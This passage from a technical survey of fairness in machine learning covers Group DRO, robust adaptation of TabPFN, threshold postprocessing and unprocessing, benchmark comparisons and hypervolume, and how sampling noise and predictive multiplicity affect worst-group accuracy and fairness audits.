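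A strong penalty on large parameters, or stopping the training early, prevents the network from fitting every photograph. The training objective then affects which photographs it gets wrong. Ordinary training leaves many of the errors in the smallest group, where they hardly change the average. Group DRO does not, and its average accuracy was two to three points lower as a result. Regularisation alone made the worst group's accuracy even lower, so the improvement required both regularisation and group DRO.

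Even a regularised network can fit a small group too closely. In a task with photographs of birds, accuracy for the smallest group, which had 56 training photographs, was 15.4 percentage points lower on new photographs than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add *C*/√*n*ₖ to each group's training loss before deciding which group is worst off, where *n*ₖ is the group's size and *C* is a setting the developer tunes. With *C* = 1, a group of 100 records gets an extra 0.10 and a group of 10,000 gets 0.01. This keeps a small group's weight high even when its training loss looks low.

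*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) later tested Group DRO on training sets of about 800 records. The method classified many more members of the minority groups correctly, but its predictions were less confident and accuracy sometimes fell for the majority. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, focusing on the worst case does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups on measures such as equalised odds, although some studies have found an improvement.

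### Robust adaptation of tabular foundation models

Gardner and colleagues found that, on tabular data with groups defined only by race and sex, Group DRO with an ordinary neural network did worse than XGBoost. In October 2026, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* applied the Group DRO objective to a stronger type of model and reported large gains.

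The method, DR-TFM, starts from a pretrained model called TabPFN. To predict a person's income, TabPFN compares the person with labelled training records and gives each record an attention weight. The total weight on high earners is the predicted probability of a high income. DR-TFM trains only a small part of the network, which affects these weights and has 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model). On average, adapting the model took 24 seconds per dataset, compared with 214 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

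DR-TFM works without data on race or sex. Its main version splits the training records with each label into two clusters of similar records, then runs Group DRO, with the adjustment for group size, on the four estimated groups. In a simulation with two large and two small groups, TabPFN typically gave only 23% of its attention to a small group's records when it classified a member of that group. After the adaptation, the figure was 56%.

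On ACSIncome, with training and testing in the same state, average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1%, while mean group accuracy fell slightly, from 79.6% to 79.2%. A second version, which trains for the worst mixture of predictions based on different subsets of the records, reached 71.2% worst-group accuracy and 80.0% mean group accuracy. On five other benchmarks, including *Adult*, the main version raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6%.

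These figures use groups that combine an attribute with the label, which is why TabPFN's worst-group accuracy on *Adult* is only 49%, although good classifiers are right about 85% of the time overall. On ACSIncome, worst-group accuracy is the average of the lowest accuracy among the four groups for sex and the lowest among the four for race. Mean group accuracy weights the four groups equally, so it is not overall accuracy, which the results do not include.

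The improvement could therefore come mainly from a better balance between high and low earners. One baseline seems to test this by fine-tuning TabPFN with extra weight on the rarer label. It barely helps, with a worst-group accuracy of 48.4% on the five benchmarks and 67.6% on ACSIncome, but this result is suspiciously weak. About 24% of people in *Adult* are high earners, so the weights should have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.24, which would identify many more high earners. Yet worst-group accuracy on *Adult* was 51.0% with the weights and 50.8% without them. The fine-tuning probably changed the model too little for the weights to matter. None of the 30 baseline methods lowers the threshold for everyone.

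Methods that know the true groups give a better indication. The table shows worst-group accuracy on ACSIncome:

| Method | Uses true groups | Arizona | Massachusetts | Michigan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | No | 59.9% | 77.0% | 63.5% | 66.8% |
| TabPFN, labels balanced | No | 61.4% | 76.7% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| DR-TFM, main version | No | 70.4% | 70.9% | 71.9% | 71.1% |
| Fair-TabICL, groups balanced | Yes | 74.4% | 78.7% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
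| DR-TFM, main version | Yes | 76.4% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Group DRO, ordinary neural network | Yes | 78.4% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 78.0% |

Fair-TabICL gives a pretrained model labelled records balanced across the groups, with no robust training. On ACSIncome this worked better than DR-TFM with estimated groups, and on the five other benchmarks it reached 72.0%, close to DR-TFM's 72.6%. So balancing the groups can achieve most of the gain without a minimax objective, much as equal sampling did in the intensive-care example. The ordinary neural network trained with Group DRO had the highest average on ACSIncome, so the pretrained model gave no advantage there once the true groups were known.

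The average also masks a failure in Massachusetts, where DR-TFM with estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%. With the true groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 79.3%, so the method probably failed because the clusters did not match the groups in the evaluation. A developer without data on race or sex could not detect such a failure, because checking worst-group accuracy requires that data.

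The choice of groups also helps to explain why some studies found these gains while others found no benefit over a strong unconstrained model. Suppose that 30% of a demographic group are high earners, and that robust training raises the group's true-positive rate from 60% to 78% and its false-positive rate from 8% to 21%. If the groups are also split by label, the lowest accuracy rises from 60% to 78%. But accuracy for the whole demographic group falls from 82.4% to 78.7%, because low earners outnumber high earners and the classifier now misclassifies more of them.

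## Comparing methods on an equal footing

Different definitions of the groups are only one reason why studies disagree about which method is best. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024) collected the accuracies that five papers on fair classification report for *Adult*, which range from about 68% to about 85%. Two of the five are below the 76% that a developer would get by predicting a low income for everyone. Han and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in how researchers prepared and split the data. Fairness methods usually change accuracy on *Adult* by only a few points, so comparing figures from different papers is a poor way to judge which method is better.

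Friedler and colleagues compared fairness methods on several datasets in 2019 and found that the results depended on how the records were split into training and test sets, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Using the same split for every method removes one difference between them, but a comparison can still mislead if the methods start from different models or end with different gaps.

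### Unequal models and unequal slack

Cruz and Hardt found both errors in earlier comparisons with postprocessing. Suppose a paper applies a new training method to boosted trees and gets 80% accuracy with an equalised odds gap of five points. It compares this with logistic regression using a separate threshold for each group, which gets 76% accuracy and no gap. The new method seems four points more accurate.

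That lead could arise even if the new method had no merit, as figures from earlier examples show. On ACSIncome, boosted trees were 2.6 points more accurate than logistic regression before any intervention. In the relaxed-threshold example, allowing a gap of five points raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Together these differences total 4.2 points, slightly more than the apparent lead.

Methods often differ in slack because training methods seldom reach exact parity, while popular postprocessing software enforces it exactly. Cruz and Hardt's linear program, described earlier, solves this by finding the best thresholds for any chosen slack. Differences between the underlying models need a separate fix, because a method that changes the training may not produce an unconstrained model to compare with.

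### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt recover such a model by *unprocessing*. They take the scores of a model trained for fairness and choose each group's threshold to minimize errors. This is postprocessing with unlimited slack, meaning no limit on the gap.

In the earlier example, reweighing gave a score of 62% to a woman with a 40% chance of a high income, and a score of 44% to a man with a 55% chance. With a threshold of 50% for both groups, the model predicts a high income for her and a low one for him. Unprocessing would set the thresholds at about 71% for women and 39% for men, which reverses both predictions and restores the unweighted model's decisions.

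Now suppose that model A is unconstrained, with 82% accuracy and a gap of 20 points, and model B comes from a fairness method, with 79% accuracy and a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. A developer can compare them in three steps:

1. Unprocess both models. A hardly changes, while B might rise to 81% accuracy with a gap of 18 points.
2. Compare the unprocessed accuracies. A's scores are better, by 82% to 81%.
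3. Postprocess A with a slack of 5 points. If its accuracy is then 80%, it beats B at the same gap.

If B had instead reached 83% after unprocessing, its training method would have produced better scores, and the developer should set the thresholds on those scores.

Unprocessing barely affects an ordinary model if its scores match the true probabilities in every group, because the same threshold is then best for all groups.

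### The 11,000-model comparison

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of model and method. Four were ordinary boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They also combined each of these models with three methods: learned fair representations, exponentiated gradient, and a method that removes correlations between the features and the group. Grid search worked with three of the four models, and the last combination was FairGBM.

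They trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models per experiment. There were eleven experiments. Five used tasks from the American Community Survey with four racial groups, five repeated those tasks with only white and Black people, and one used a survey of medical care. For the census tasks, the procedure was as follows:

1. Split the records into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
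2. Train the 1,000 models.
3. Unprocess every model on the validation data and select the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
4. Set thresholds on that model's scores for every slack from zero up to its own gap, in steps of one point.
5. Measure these versions and the 1,000 original models on the test data.

In all eleven experiments, thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Thresholding was also much faster. Exponentiated gradient took roughly ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, while solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

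The selected model was an ordinary one for income and public health insurance, but in the other three tasks with four groups it was a boosted-tree model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may gain from their longer computing time. These models may also have been selected partly by chance, because each experiment included 250 boosted-tree models with a fairness method and only 50 without.

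The result agrees with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues that postprocessing a nearly optimal score is nearly optimal. Woodworth and colleagues constructed exceptions in 2017, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. Their evidence is weaker for the medical survey, whose 49,075 records gave wide confidence intervals. It is also weaker for two of the tasks with two racial groups, where the most accurate model had a gap below one point before any intervention, so the methods had little to improve.

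### What the comparison leaves open

Cruz and Hardt measured overall accuracy and the equalised odds gap, not worst-group accuracy. Their frontier cannot show how to raise worst-group accuracy, because unprocessing already gives each group its most accurate threshold. Better scores could still help the worst-off group, but the study did not include minimax training, which is designed to find such scores.

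Narrowing the gap can greatly reduce accuracy for the worst-off group. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, postprocessing lowered the worst accuracy of any intersectional group by 13.3 points on average. The loss was only 3.2 points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of a group's true-positive and true-negative rates. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore came from a change in the balance between false positives and false negatives, which affects accuracy more when one label is much more common than the other.

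The study also does not establish which method is best for a developer who is not allowed to use group membership when making decisions, and so cannot set a separate threshold for each group. It does not cover images or text either.

### Rankings that change with the settings

The Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) compares methods that change how neural networks are trained. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on ten tabular and four image datasets. HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between the predictions and the group, gave the best overall trade-off. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict the group from the first network's predictions and trains the first to prevent this, was the least stable method. On both tabular and image data, the gaps between groups fluctuated more than accuracy during training, so a method's apparent fairness can depend on when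 training stops.

Han and colleagues first checked whether ordinary training produced a gap worth reducing. On the California ACSIncome data, accuracy was 82.3% and the demographic parity gap between men and women was 9.1 points. On an employment prediction task, the gap was only 0.6 points, and they advise against using that task. But the task's score for unequal error rates was 10.8 points, so it might still suit a study of equalised odds.

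Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, used FFB's code to test whether FFB's ranking of methods would hold under other settings. They varied the batch size (the number of records in each training step), the step size and the shape of the network. On *Adult*, HSIC did best with FFB's settings, but two other penalties equalled or beat it under other settings. With large batches and large steps, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, and adversarial debiasing was among the few that gave small gaps.

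Pooling the datasets had also hidden a weakness of HSIC, which estimates dependence by comparing pairs of records within a batch. HSIC was not the clear winner on COMPAS or on a dataset of 1,000 German credit records, where the batches were small. When Ganesh and colleagues compared each method at its best settings, several had similar trade-offs on almost every dataset.

They suggest choosing between such methods on other grounds, such as computing time. On ACSIncome, a direct penalty on the demographic parity gap took about seven minutes to train, the same as ordinary training, while HSIC took nearly ten. The methods also differ in how arbitrary their individual predictions are. On *Adult*, the predictions of ordinary models with similar accuracy differed from one another for 17% of people, compared with 30% for the direct penalty and 47% for adversarial debiasing.

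### Rankings that change with the question

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, compared ten methods on six datasets while varying the definition of fairness, the grouping and the form of the output. They report the best performance each method achieved with its unfairness below a chosen cap, which suits a developer who has a limit in mind. The table gives results for predicting public health insurance, with two groups and demographic parity as the aim. Each column uses the loosest cap that they tried for that kind of output:

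| Method | AUC, fairness measured on scores | Accuracy, fairness measured on yes-or-no predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Penalty during training (Fairret KL) | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Separate thresholds | 69.5% | 78.9% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 71.1% | 72.3% |

Separate thresholds look poor in the first column, because they produce only yes-or-no decisions, and excellent in the second. The first column is relevant to a developer who will give the scores to a human decision-maker, and the second is relevant to one who will automate the decision.

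Exponentiated gradient's accuracy of 72.3% needs a different explanation. The model without an intervention had a violation of 0.11, so meeting the cap of 0.10 should have barely reduced accuracy. The shortfall probably comes from how the method was combined with the neural network. Cruz and Hardt found exponentiated gradient to be one of the two best training methods when they combined it with boosted trees.

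Caps from different studies may also mean different things. Defrance and colleagues divide each group's rate by the overall rate and subtract 1. If a classifier selects 20% of everyone and 24% of one group, the violation is 0.20, although the difference is only four percentage points.

They also tested the effect of biased labels by training models on people's guesses about how well pupils would do at school, then measuring accuracy against both the guesses and the pupils' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses but more accurate on the actual results. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses had the worse one on the actual results. The dataset has only 856 records, but the reversal shows that a comparison with wrong test labels can still mislead when every method gets the same splits and tuning.

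### One number for a whole frontier

A frontier is harder to rank than a single model, so many researchers summarise it by its *hypervolume*. They choose a reference point with low accuracy and a large gap, draw a rectangle from it to each model on the frontier, and measure the total area the rectangles cover. Saini and colleagues favour a larger area because it indicates a wider range of trade-offs and often a frontier closer to the best possible one.

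Suppose method P offers two models, one with 82% accuracy and a gap of 10 points and the other with 78% and 2 points. Method Q offers one model with 81% and 4 points. With a reference point of 73% accuracy and a gap of 15 points, Q's area is

(81 − 73) × (15 − 4) = 88.

P's rectangles have areas of 45 and 65 and overlap by 25, so P scores 85. Q wins.

That reference point follows the rule in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026), which sets it five points worse than the worst accuracy and the worst gap among all the methods. If we add a third method whose only model has 73% accuracy and a gap of 20 points, the reference point moves to 68% and 25 points, even though this model is worse than every model from P and Q. P then scores 290 and Q scores 273, so the winner changes even though P and Q still have the same models.

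*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) deliberately moves the reference point to favour fairness, on the grounds that the fairness loss is harder to reduce. This is a value judgement, though a legitimate one if the paper states it. The same is true of simpler scores, such as accuracy minus a fixed multiple of the gap. Kher and colleagues describe that multiple as a policy preference rather than something to estimate from data.

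Adding a model to a frontier, even a bad one, can never reduce the frontier's hypervolume. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) therefore also reports an *inverted* hypervolume, which is measured from the best corner of the chart, so a smaller area is better. A method that produces some very good models and some poor ones does well on the standard score but badly on the inverted one.

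The table compares their own method, GFB, which learns features designed for later thresholding, with two others. FairBayes sets group thresholds on ordinary scores, and FairBiNN needs a new model for each trade-off:

| Method | *Adult*, standard | *Adult*, inverted | COMPAS, standard | COMPAS, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBayes | 0.785 | 0.253 | 0.760 | 0.172 |
| FairBiNN | 0.755 | 0.351 | 0.841 | 0.216 |
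| GFB | 0.801 | 0.251 | 0.816 | 0.140 |

On COMPAS, FairBiNN has the best standard score and GFB has the best inverted score. On Adult, GFB beats ordinary thresholds by less than the standard deviation on both scores, so the special features may add nothing there. Sakata and Fukuchi report that moving the reference point left the rankings largely unchanged.

Neither score shows where on the frontier a method is better. A method can score higher because of models with very small gaps, even if a particular developer would never use those models. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) compares two methods more directly, by taking the difference between the best fairness each achieves at the same level of performance and adding up these differences over all levels.

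Hypervolume can also reward levelling down. In the earlier hospital example, model E increases the hypervolume when accuracy is plotted against the gap, because E has no gap, but not when overall accuracy is plotted against worst-group accuracy.

### Recent comparisons and the worst-off group

Gardner and colleagues reported the accuracy of the worst-off demographic group in 2022, but large comparisons from 2025 and 2026 seldom do. Kenfack and colleagues don't report it in their 120-task comparison. They also warn readers to treat their results as a comparison of published methods rather than a controlled test of the fairness objective, because the models differ in other ways too.

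Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, come closer by reporting results for each group. They applied eight methods to 44 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model, using 20 random splits for each. In the 32 combinations with a single protected attribute, the methods significantly raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 64% of cases and lowered the advantaged group's in 52%. Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern rather than levelling down.

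Whether these changes raise accuracy depends on the group's base rate. On average, reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate by 5.5 points and its false-positive rate by 3.8, which would raise accuracy only if the base rate were above about 41%. For women in *Adult*, whose base rate is 11%, changes of that size would lower accuracy by nearly three points. Postprocessing with equalised odds raised the two rates by an average of 2.5 and 5.7 points respectively, so the base rate would have to exceed about 70% for accuracy to rise.

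Chen, Li and colleagues also tried applying the strongest of the eight methods only to the disadvantaged group. This kept that group's gains, left the advantaged group's results unchanged and gave similar overall accuracy. The overall selection rate was about one point higher than when they applied the method to everyone, which could be a problem for an employer with a fixed number of places.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reports worst-group accuracy for many methods, but its groups combine an attribute with the label. It also tests models on ACSIncome data from a different state than the training records, which shows a difference that a ranking based on one state would not. The pretrained model with balanced labels fell from 67.6% to 64.6% in the new states, while Fair-TabICL, which balances the true groups,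 stayed at about 76%.

### A protocol and a results table

A developer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the terms of the comparison before training anything:

1. Choose the groups, the gap measure and the form of output, and decide whether a method may use the group when it makes decisions. Compare only methods that meet the same conditions.
2. Give every method the same training, validation and test records, and repeat the comparison on several splits.
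3. Combine every method with the same base models, including boosted trees. Enter the unconstrained model as a competitor, both with and without group thresholds.
4. Try the same number of settings for each method, and record the computing time. If a method has several variants, they should share its allowance.
5. Vary the slack, penalty or cap to trace a whole frontier. Choose the models on validation data, then measure them on the test data.
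6. Compare methods at the same gap, and separately at the same overall accuracy. Plot overall accuracy against worst-group accuracy as well as against the gap.

Comparing the methods on more than one dataset is better than using only one. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) provides 44 tabular datasets with suggested protected attributes and preprocessing, although nearly 60% of them come from the United States.

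The results table should have one row for each selected model and the columns below. A reader can then check a claim that one method is better by finding two rows with the same base model, the same gap and the same use of the group, and comparing the accuracy of every group.

| Column heading | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Method and base model | Both names, such as "exponentiated gradient, boosted trees" |
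| Use of the group | In training, at the time of the decision, or both |
| Tuning | The number of settings tried and the total computing time |
| Selection rule | How validation data decided the choice, such as "highest accuracy with a gap below 5 points" |
| Overall accuracy | The test result, with the constant rule's accuracy in the first row |
| Unprocessed accuracy | Accuracy after removing the constraint, which reveals unequal base models |
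| Accuracy of each group | One figure per group, with its number of test records |
| Worst-group accuracy | The lowest of those figures and the name of the group |
| Error rates of each group | True-positive and false-positive rates, from which a reader can calculate other gaps |
| Gap | The chosen measure on the test data, next to the slack allowed in training |
| Change for each group | The difference from the unconstrained model, which reveals levelling down |
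| Spread | The variation of each result across splits and training runs |

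## Telling a real difference from noise

Every figure in a results table is subject to random variation because it comes from a limited number of test records and from one of many models that the same procedure could have produced. This variation is largest for small groups, so a small group can look like the worst-off one by chance.

### How precise a group's accuracy is

If a model is right for a share *A* of the *n* test records from a group, the standard error of that accuracy is

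√(*A*(1 − *A*) / *n*),

and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 161 people and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval runs from about 74% to 86%.

| People in the group | 95% interval around 80% | Average lowest accuracy among twelve such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 66% |
| 161 | ±6 points | 75% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 78% |
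| 10,000 | ±0.8 points | 79% |

The last column assumes that the model's true accuracy is 80% in all twelve groups. By chance, it will do a little better on the test records from some groups and a little worse on others. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the twelve results, so with 161 people in each group it averages about 75%. The highest averages about 85%, so the groups appear to differ by up to ten points when their true accuracy is the same. Adding groups increases the error, and the lowest of fifty such groups would average about 73%.

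*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the common measures of disparity between groups all have this upward bias. The bias is hard to avoid with intersectional groups, which can be very small. In *Adult*, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

They recommend measuring disparity by the variance of the groups' accuracies, because its bias has a simple formula:

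expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups.

A developer can estimate the last term and subtract it. In the example, sampling alone would produce an average observed variance of 9.9 squared percentage points.

Confidence intervals for such a measure usually come from the *bootstrap*, which redraws the test records at random many times and recalculates the measure each time. Each redraw adds a second round of sampling noise, so the bootstrapped variance in the example would average about twice 9.9. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the noise twice. In their example on *Adult*, the disparity was statistically significant with the uncorrected measures but not with the corrected one. However, the corrected variance describes how much the groups differ overall, not how badly the worst-off group fares.

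### Getting a better estimate for the worst-off group

The simplest precaution is to leave out very small groups when calculating worst-group accuracy. But a cutoff of 25 people, which some studies use, still allows an error of 16 points either way. A percentage cutoff does not guarantee precision either. New York City's rules for audits of automated hiring tools allow auditors to exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which could mean 20 people in one audit and 10,000 in another. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people. A developer can instead report these groups separately with their intervals, or combine several survey years to get more records.

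Intervals also need to be wider when a developer wants them to hold for many groups at once. For 95% confidence that all twelve intervals contain their groups' true accuracies, each must extend about nine points either way instead of six.

The developer can estimate the accuracy of the group that looks worst by splitting the test records in half, using one half to find the group and the other to measure its accuracy. In the example, the second measurement would average 80%, the true figure. When the groups really do differ, the developer may pick a group that is not the worst, so the second measurement can overestimate worst-group accuracy on average. The lowest group accuracy in the original measurement is too low on average, so the two figures give a rough range.

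Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one when both are tested on the same people, because only the people for whom their predictions differ affect the comparison. Suppose two models disagree on 16 of the 161 people in a group, and the new model is correct for 11 of them and the old model for 5. The new model is then 3.7 points more accurate, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Testing each model on different people would have given a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 95% interval for the same-person comparison still runs from about one point worse to nearly nine points better, so the group is too small to show that the new model is an improvement. At the same rate of disagreement, measuring a difference to within one point would take about 3,800 people from that group.

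All these intervals treat the model as fixed. To find out whether a method would help again, the developer also has to retrain the model with different data splits and random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). Repeated splits of one dataset share many records, so ten splits provide less evidence than ten new samples would.

### An audit repeated 560 times

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Yash Vardhan Tomar measured how much a fairness audit's conclusions change when someone reruns it. The audits used American Community Survey data from four years and all fifty states. They covered four tasks: predicting income, employment, public health insurance and whether someone had moved. Tomar ran each task on 28 splits of the data, 25 of which held out one state for testing, with five random seeds per split, for a total of 560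 combinations.

Each audit compared five candidates, mostly built on logistic regression:

- the unconstrained model
- reweighing
- feature mixing, which creates extra training records by blending people with the same label from different states or years
- protected-group mixing, which blends people from different demographic groups in the same way
- threshold optimisation, which sets group thresholds to satisfy equalised odds

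Tomar grouped people by race, by sex and by both. Of the 18 possible combinations of race and sex, about 12 had at least 25 test records, and their median size was 161 records. Each audit then recommended one candidate under each of four rules, such as "highest worst-group accuracy".

When Tomar reran an audit with a new seed and complete demographic data, the recommended method changed in 53.8% of comparisons. When the rule was to recommend the method with the highest worst-group accuracy, it changed in 66.1%. Picking one of the five candidates at random each time would change the recommendation in 80% of comparisons, so this rule was not much more consistent than chance.

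The average effects of the methods help to explain this. The table shows changes from the unconstrained model in percentage points, with groups defined by race and sex together:

| Method | Overall accuracy, all tasks | Worst-group accuracy, all tasks | Equalised odds gap, all tasks | Overall accuracy, income | Worst-group accuracy, income | Equalised odds gap, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
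| Feature mixing | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Reweighing | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Protected-group mixing | −1.0 | −1.1 | +0.1 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Threshold optimisation | −13.3 | −13.3 | −8.7 | −9.5 | −13.2 | −13.6 |

Reweighing had almost no effect on accuracy, overall or for the worst-off group. On average, worst-group accuracy differed by less than a quarter of a point between the unconstrained model, reweighing and feature mixing. A typical group has 161 people, so which of the three is highest is largely due to chance.

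The study's main purpose was to see what happens when some demographic data are missing. Tomar hid the race and sex of some or all people from the methods but kept them for the evaluation. The recommendation then differed from the one with complete data in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than in the reruns. In about half of these cases, the recommended method had led by less than one point in at least one of the two audits.

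With no demographic data, the figure rose to 60.2%, but this is misleading. Reweighing and protected-group mixing have no effect without group labels, so they produced results identical to the unconstrained model's, and the audit broke the tie alphabetically. Counting the three identical candidates as one lowers the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar acknowledges that the two baselines are not equivalent. Hiding the labels left the sampled records the same, whereas a new seed also changed which records the audit used. The 53.8% therefore includes sampling variation that the 37.3% does not. Reruns on the same records would probably agree more often, and some of the missing-data figures might then exceed the rerun figure.

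### What the audits found about threshold optimisation

The 13.3-point losses are far too large to be noise, but they overstate how much accuracy careful postprocessing would lose. Tomar's thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, while the other methods were designed for ordinary accuracy. In balanced accuracy, the overall loss was 5.7 points, more than the 3.2 points mentioned earlier for the worst-off group. Tomar's postprocessing also had to satisfy equalised odds across many groups, some with few validation records.

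Tomar concludes that the method levelled down, because the worst-off group lost no more than the population did. That is true of the average over the four tasks, but on the income task the worst-off group lost 13.2 points and the population lost 9.5. The per-task results do not include balanced accuracy, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the choice of thresholds.

The group with the worst accuracy can also change after an intervention, so Tomar followed each group from one model to the other and recorded how much more accuracy the hardest-hit group lost than the population did. The median was 7.6 points, but this is weak evidence that one group suffered most of the harm, because the hardest-hit group is the most extreme of about a dozen noisy results. Two unconstrained models that differed only in their seed gave 5.6 points on the same measure. In balanced accuracy,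 the figure was 5.6 points for threshold optimisation and 6.2 for the models that differed only in seed.

Another check covered cases in which a method had narrowed the gap by race or by sex by at least one point. Tomar counted how often the same change had widened the gap between intersectional groups by at least one point or lowered their worst accuracy by at least half a point:

| Comparison with an unconstrained model | Share of cases with harm to intersectional groups |
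|---|---|
| Threshold optimisation | 94.2% |
| Protected-group mixing | 65.4% |
| Another unconstrained model with a new seed | 55.0% |
| Feature mixing | 36.2% |
| Reweighing | 29.6% |

The figure for threshold optimisation comes mostly from models that a sensible auditor would reject, since only 1.7% of its cases had an overall accuracy within one point of the unconstrained model's. Among those cases, the share was 61.7% (95% interval 53.5% to 70.1%), so the true share may be no higher than the 55.0% from reruns. The low figure for reweighing is less reassuring than it looks, because reweighing used the same records as the model it was compared with, while the reruns used different records.

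The group with the lowest accuracy also often changed between runs, so an auditor cannot reliably identify it from a single run. It changed in 58.4% of reruns of the unconstrained model, and in 73.4% of cases where threshold optimisation lowered the worst accuracy among intersectional groups. The 15-point difference is statistically significant, but the comparison is again unequal because the rerun figure appears to cover every pair of runs, including those in which worst-group accuracy did not fall.

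Replacing logistic regression with random forests left the harm from threshold optimisation almost the same, at 93.5%. Recommendations became less stable, changing in 41.1% of the missing-data comparisons, so an auditor who changes the model type needs to measure again how much results vary between reruns. Tomar simulated the missing data with simple rules, and real gaps in demographic records may follow other patterns.

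### Different answers from equally good models

Two models can have the same accuracy and the same gaps between groups but disagree about many individuals. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) measure it partly by *ambiguity*, the share of people who get different predictions from at least two of the competing models. Ambiguity can be high even when overall results are good. For example, ten models could each misclassify a different 10% of every group. All ten would be 90% accurate with no accuracy gap, but for every person, one model would be wrong and the other nine right.

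Fairness methods can make the disagreement worse. Long and colleagues give an example of a classifier that uses a single cut-off. The most accurate cut-off produces a 15-point gap in error rates, above the limit of 10. Two others, one lower and one higher, meet the limit and are as accurate as each other. The decision for anyone who falls between those two depends on which one the developer happens to choose.

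The same effect appeared in results from a Brazilian university entrance exam. Fairness methods reduced the average gap in true- and false-positive rates from 28 to 4 points, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the methods made the scores of about half the people vary much more from one seed to another. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of people, so the effect depends on the method.

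Ganesh and colleagues found that ambiguity for neural networks on ACSIncome was 26% with ordinary training and between 32% and 75% with seven fairness methods. On COMPAS, a much smaller dataset, it was 93% even with ordinary training. A person's prediction counts as ambiguous if even one model gives a different result, so adding models can raise the figure but never lower it. Methods should therefore be compared using the same number of models.

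In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper and colleagues use a measure without this problem. They train 101 models on random resamples of the training data. A person's *self-consistency* is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, agree about that person. If *a* models predict a high income and *b* predict a low one, it equals

1 − 2*ab* / ((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, it was close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter of people, so their predictions were nearly random. On *Adult* it was above 0.9 for most people, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

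### Whether averaging models narrows the gaps

Averaging many models makes predictions more stable. Long and colleagues averaged the scores of random forests trained with a fairness method. On the Brazilian data, averages of 30 models varied no more between seeds than single unconstrained forests did, and the gap in error rates stayed small. On a survey of American high-school students, 17 models were enough. They have no proof that an average of fair models is always fair, and training so many models is impractical when each one is large.

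Cooper and colleagues make a stronger claim. They report that on most standard datasets, the differences in error between groups nearly disappear once they allow for arbitrary predictions, even without a fairness method. Their procedure takes a majority vote and makes no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75, which with 101 models means that fewer than 87 agree. In a second version, each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote of many models, so fewer people go without a prediction. The table shows results for this version, with groups defined by sex:

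| Data and model | Men's accuracy, single model | Men's accuracy, averaged | Accuracy gap, single model | Accuracy gap, averaged | No prediction (women, men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adult*, logistic regression | 80.9% | 81.1% | 11.3 points | 11.4 points | 0.3%, 0.8% |
| *Adult*, decision tree | 76.9% | 82.5% | 12.3 points | 10.9 points | 3.4%, 6.9% |
| ACSIncome (California), logistic regression | 77.6% | 77.7% | 0.9 points | 1.0 points | 0.3%, 0.2% |
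| ACSIncome (California), decision tree | 74.2% | 84.1% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 13.3%, 14.1% |

Men have lower accuracy than women in every row, which answers the earlier question about ACSIncome for California. The gap there was small even before averaging. On *Adult*, which Cooper and colleagues treat as an exception, the gap remained large after averaging.

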